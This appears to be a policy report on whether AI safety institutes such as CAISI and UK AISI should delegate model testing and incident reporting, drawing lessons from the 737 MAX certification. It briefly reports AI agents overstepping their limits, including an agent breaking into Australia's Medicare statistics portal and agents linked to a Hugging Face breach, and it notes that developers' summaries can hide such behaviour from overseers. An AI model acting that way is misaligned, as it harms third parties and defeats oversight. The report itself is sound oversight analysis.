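| Fewer skilled staff lead to worse requests | Skilled investigators have obtained better data by spotting gaps | Indirect |
| Worse requests lead to more reliance on summaries | The certification of the 737 MAX | One case, from another industry |
| Reliance on summaries leads to missed errors | The 737 MAX, and OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach | Fairly good |

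Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If people accept lower pay at an institute because they want to test unreleased models, an institute that stopped testing would lose its main way to recruit them. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence that testers have left an institute for this reason.

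There is better evidence that skill improves requests. METR's investigators noticed gaps in the transcripts OpenAI first gave them, and their questions led the company to supply over four times as many. Testing experience also helped American officials decide what to ask of developers. The October 2026 federal guidance on AI incidents draws partly on CAISSI's secure tests of frontier models, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Neither example shows what happens when an institute loses such skills.

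Accurate summaries can also mislead. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how AI agents are evaluated, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may book the flight correctly but make a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who examines all its steps would notice. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its agent completed 95% of bookings while leaving out the most worrying behaviour.

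### The 737 MAX

Aviation has the best-documented case of delegation going wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs in the United States, but lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing used this programme, called Organization Designation Authorization, to certify the 737 MAX, according to World of Aviation.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development, letting it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff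 knew of this change but key certification engineers did not.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, investigated the certification of the 737 MAX and published its findings in October 2019 (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). The panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the plane's MCAS software (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). The FAA was also too little involved, and knew too little about what MCAS did, to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority (Insurance Journal, 2019).

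In February 2021, the inspector general reported in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both organisations had followed the established certification process. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model, and communication gaps added to the problem. World of Aviation reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees.

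These findings strongly support the claim that an overseer can miss a fatal problem when it relies on the manufacturer's account. They are weaker evidence that delegation erodes an overseer's skills, since the FAA may equally have delegated because it already had too few specialists. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the international panel as writing that, with adequate FAA engagement and oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise ...".

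Several features of the case apply to AI. The manufacturer understood the product much better than the government did, the technology was new, and the product changed after early assessments. Boeing's employees had to judge a product their employer's profits depended on, as a developer's safety staff do. One part of the FAA had information that did not reach the people who needed it, which could also happen if one agency collected AI incident reports and another tested the models.

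The main difference is legal. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft until Boeing answered its questions, whereas neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a release. Boeing's designated employees formally acted for the FAA, while a developer's testers have no such duty to an institute. The FAA also had decades of experience in certifying aircraft, so it had skills to lose. Safety institutes date only from 2023 and may never build comparable skills if they delegate from the start.

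Errors are also harder to discover in AI than in aviation. Two crashes within five months exposed the faults in the 737 MAX, and official investigators examined the wreckage and records. But nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed when its agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. A false summary of an AI system's behaviour could go undetected for years if it led to no visible accident.

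### NASA's confidential reports for the FAA

The FAA has also delegated data gathering successfully. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The FAA pays for the system but handed it to NASA because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. The system has received more than two million reports.

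NASA's analysts can telephone the person who filed a report for more details. They remove anything that identifies that person before adding the report to a database that the FAA and the public can search. The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

The FAA gave up a lot by the standards in the table above. It never sees the original reports, and once NASA has removed the names, nobody can ask the reporter another question. The arrangement works because NASA has no product to sell and the reports add to what the FAA learns from its own inspectors, mandatory reports and accident investigations. The system's main limitation is that it cannot show how common a problem is, since people choose whether to report.

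A safety institute could take the role NASA has in aviation. UK AISI cannot punish developers, so it could collect near-miss reports for a future British regulator and pass on anonymous versions. By delegating collection, the regulator would give up the raw data to the institute. Anonymity would be much harder to protect than in aviation because there are so few frontier developers.

### CAISSI's position in 2026

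Most of the public evidence about the American center points to a risk of lost capacity rather than a proven loss. In June 2026, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the center to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies carried out the president's order on AI testing. The center continued to test models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, so the halt does not show that it tests less. The halt did keep outside researchers and other institutes from using the center's new findings or correcting mistakes in them.

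The center also had little influence on the government's biggest AI decision that month, to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer concluded that their results had little effect on the outcome. This is not evidence that the staff lacked skill.

The loss of leadership is easier to establish. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run CAISI temporarily after Fall resigned. The Associated Press reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, so the center has probably lost some capacity to plan its work and defend its interests.

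The informal reporting to the White House that former officials have described remains only a risk. The risk arose after months of closer control. CNA relayed a report that the commerce secretary had, about six months before October, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

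If the three officials move and nobody replaces them, the center will lose some of the people best able to judge a developer's claims. If they keep working with the center's testers, the center's findings could carry more weight with the president. Either way, developers might become less frank with the center if they expected political officials to see their answers immediately.

The center's budget has not kept up with its work. Three more developers agreed to testing in May, but the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, FedScoop reported. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. This difference largely explains why Transformer estimates UK AISI's funding at almost six times the center's, while the Associated Press puts the ratio at about eight. Both comparisons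 imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

Without a statute, the center is exposed to further changes of this kind. The House bill to write the center into law would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. A Senate bill from February would also give the center a legal basis and make it easier for the government to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

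Any bill that this Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will then control both chambers. The two bills' sponsors might therefore have to start again under new committee leaders.

### Other bodies that gather AI data

Several other American bodies now want to handle AI incidents. The Super Intelligence Force, not CAISSI, is designing the federal reporting process. The force's head, Jay Clayton, called this a central priority in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A bill of 18 November would create a board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to investigate major cyber incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes another bill that would set up a CISA pilot to recruit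 AI specialists from outside government. Members of the House have formed an AI caucus that plans to assess the causes of incidents, according to Lau and colleagues.

CAISSI never had a legal duty to collect incident reports, so it has not lost one. It can still receive voluntary reports under the October guidance, although it shares that role with the National Security Agency. The risk is that the few people who know how to investigate an AI agent's behaviour will go to work for other agencies, and that those agencies will also receive the most informative logs.

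NIST's arrangement with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, is limited evidence that CAISSI has lost capacity. In December 2025, NIST announced that it would spend $20 million on two AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE will operate both (MITRE, 2025). The award is twice CAISSI's annual appropriation, but the centers will mainly develop and promote useful AI tools, including agents, rather than test frontier models or collect incident data. NIST's announcement still described CAISSI as leading evaluations of American and adversary systems.

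The two centers will also develop ways to evaluate technology, which creates some risk for CAISI over the longer term. If MITRE's staff became the government's main experts on how agents fail in factories or power grids, CAISI would have to ask MITRE for help after an incident. NIST could limit that risk by requiring MITRE to hand over test data and software, but neither organisation's announcement mentions such a requirement.

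UK AISI's capacity is growing. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same government budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). With the logs and evidence from these investigations, UK AISI could use real failures to design better tests. If the unit keeps them to itself, the institute could become better at testing models while learning less about how they fail in practice.

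### The case for delegation

No institute could do all the work itself. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Reading them at one minute each would take one person, working 1,700 hours a year, about 4,700 years. Software can do the search, but the developer already has the records, the computers and the staff who understand the file formats. An institute would do better to check how the developer searched than to repeat the search.

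Private evaluators can often pay more than a government agency, and they can start quickly. METR and Redwood Research began work at OpenAI's offices on the day they agreed terms with the company, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. A public body might have needed more than nine days just to settle the legal terms.

Outside evaluators also have some protection from political pressure. METR published its findings on the breach in August, when CAISSI could not publish assessments. But OpenAI could redact METR's report, and the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. Moving work from a government institute to a private evaluator therefore often replaces political pressure with commercial pressure. An institute that uses evidence from both government and private evaluators has some protection, because a president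 and a company will rarely want to hide the same findings.

Delegating work can leave a public institute without a clear purpose. In the Associated Press story, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. One answer is for the institute to do the work that needs secret information or independence from the developer, and to check a sample of the rest.

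### Safeguards for delegated work

A right to the raw data is the most valuable safeguard, because an institute with the transcripts can check the summaries it receives and investigate new questions later. The agreement should also specify how long the developer or auditor must keep the data, and let the institute obtain them without the developer's approval each time. But storing the data makes the institute a target for theft, and the right is of little use if nobody on the staff can read the logs.

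When an institute can't get the raw data, a standard report form can at least make omissions visible. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, proposes that every near-miss report cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects. An institute could then ask about any section left blank, an omission it might miss in a well-written narrative.

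Repeating a sample of tests is a cheaper check on the results. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results, 10 of which are wrong. If the institute repeats 20 tests at random, it has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the wrong results. If it repeats 50, the chance rises to about 95%. But if only one result is wrong and it happens to be the most dangerous one, 50 random tests have just a 25% chance of including it. The institute should therefore always repeat the tests on which the most depends, and choose the rest at random. (The calculation assumes that the institute recognises a wrong result when it repeats the test, which is harder if a model's behaviour varies from run to run.)

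The developer must not be able to influence the repeat tests. When the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation. An institute should run its own copies of the tests, with some questions the developer has not seen. Even then, repeating a sample of the developer's tests cannot show whether the developer should have run others.

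A direct reporting line lets a developer's safety staff, or an auditor, speak to the institute without going through the company's managers. Boeing's pressure on its designated employees shows why this is useful. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to assign its own advisers to such employees at large manufacturers, and prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work. But two months later the inspector general still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high risks at Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of his recommendations, but in his view "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*). A reporting line helps only if the person who receives the warning understands it and has time to act on it.

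Secondments, or temporary postings, can give an institute skills that it cannot afford to hire permanently. Kratsios favours such "tours of duty" for CAISSI. Someone who has run tests at a developer knows which records exist and what the company calls them, so they can help the institute make requests that are much harder to evade. But they take their knowledge with them when they leave, and they may return to a company that the institute examines.

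The Senate bill of February would partly address this problem by requiring audits of temporary fellows. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further and argues that safety evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships". Strict separation would make recruitment very difficult, because many experienced testers have worked for developers. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up his shares in the company to lead the American center, but that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of his ties to Anthropic. A rule that bars people from examining their former employer for a fixed period would protect the institute's independence and restrict recruitment less.

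All of these safeguards depend on a minimum in-house team. There is no agreed size for one, and the FAA's 47 staff show that headcount alone is a poor measure. A better standard is whether the team can carry out one complete evaluation of each major developer's best model every year without outside help. If each evaluation takes four people ten weeks, five developers would require 200 weeks of work, or four to five full-time testers. Doubling that number to allow for security work, leave and departures gives a team of about ten. At $300,000 a year for each person, including overheads, the team would cost about $3 million, less than a third of CAISSI's annual appropriation, though computing would cost extra. (The staffing and cost figures are illustrative.)

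The team would have to keep testing even in years when the auditors' reports were reassuring. A finance ministry may see that as duplication, so the institute's statute or budget should provide for the testing as a separate item.
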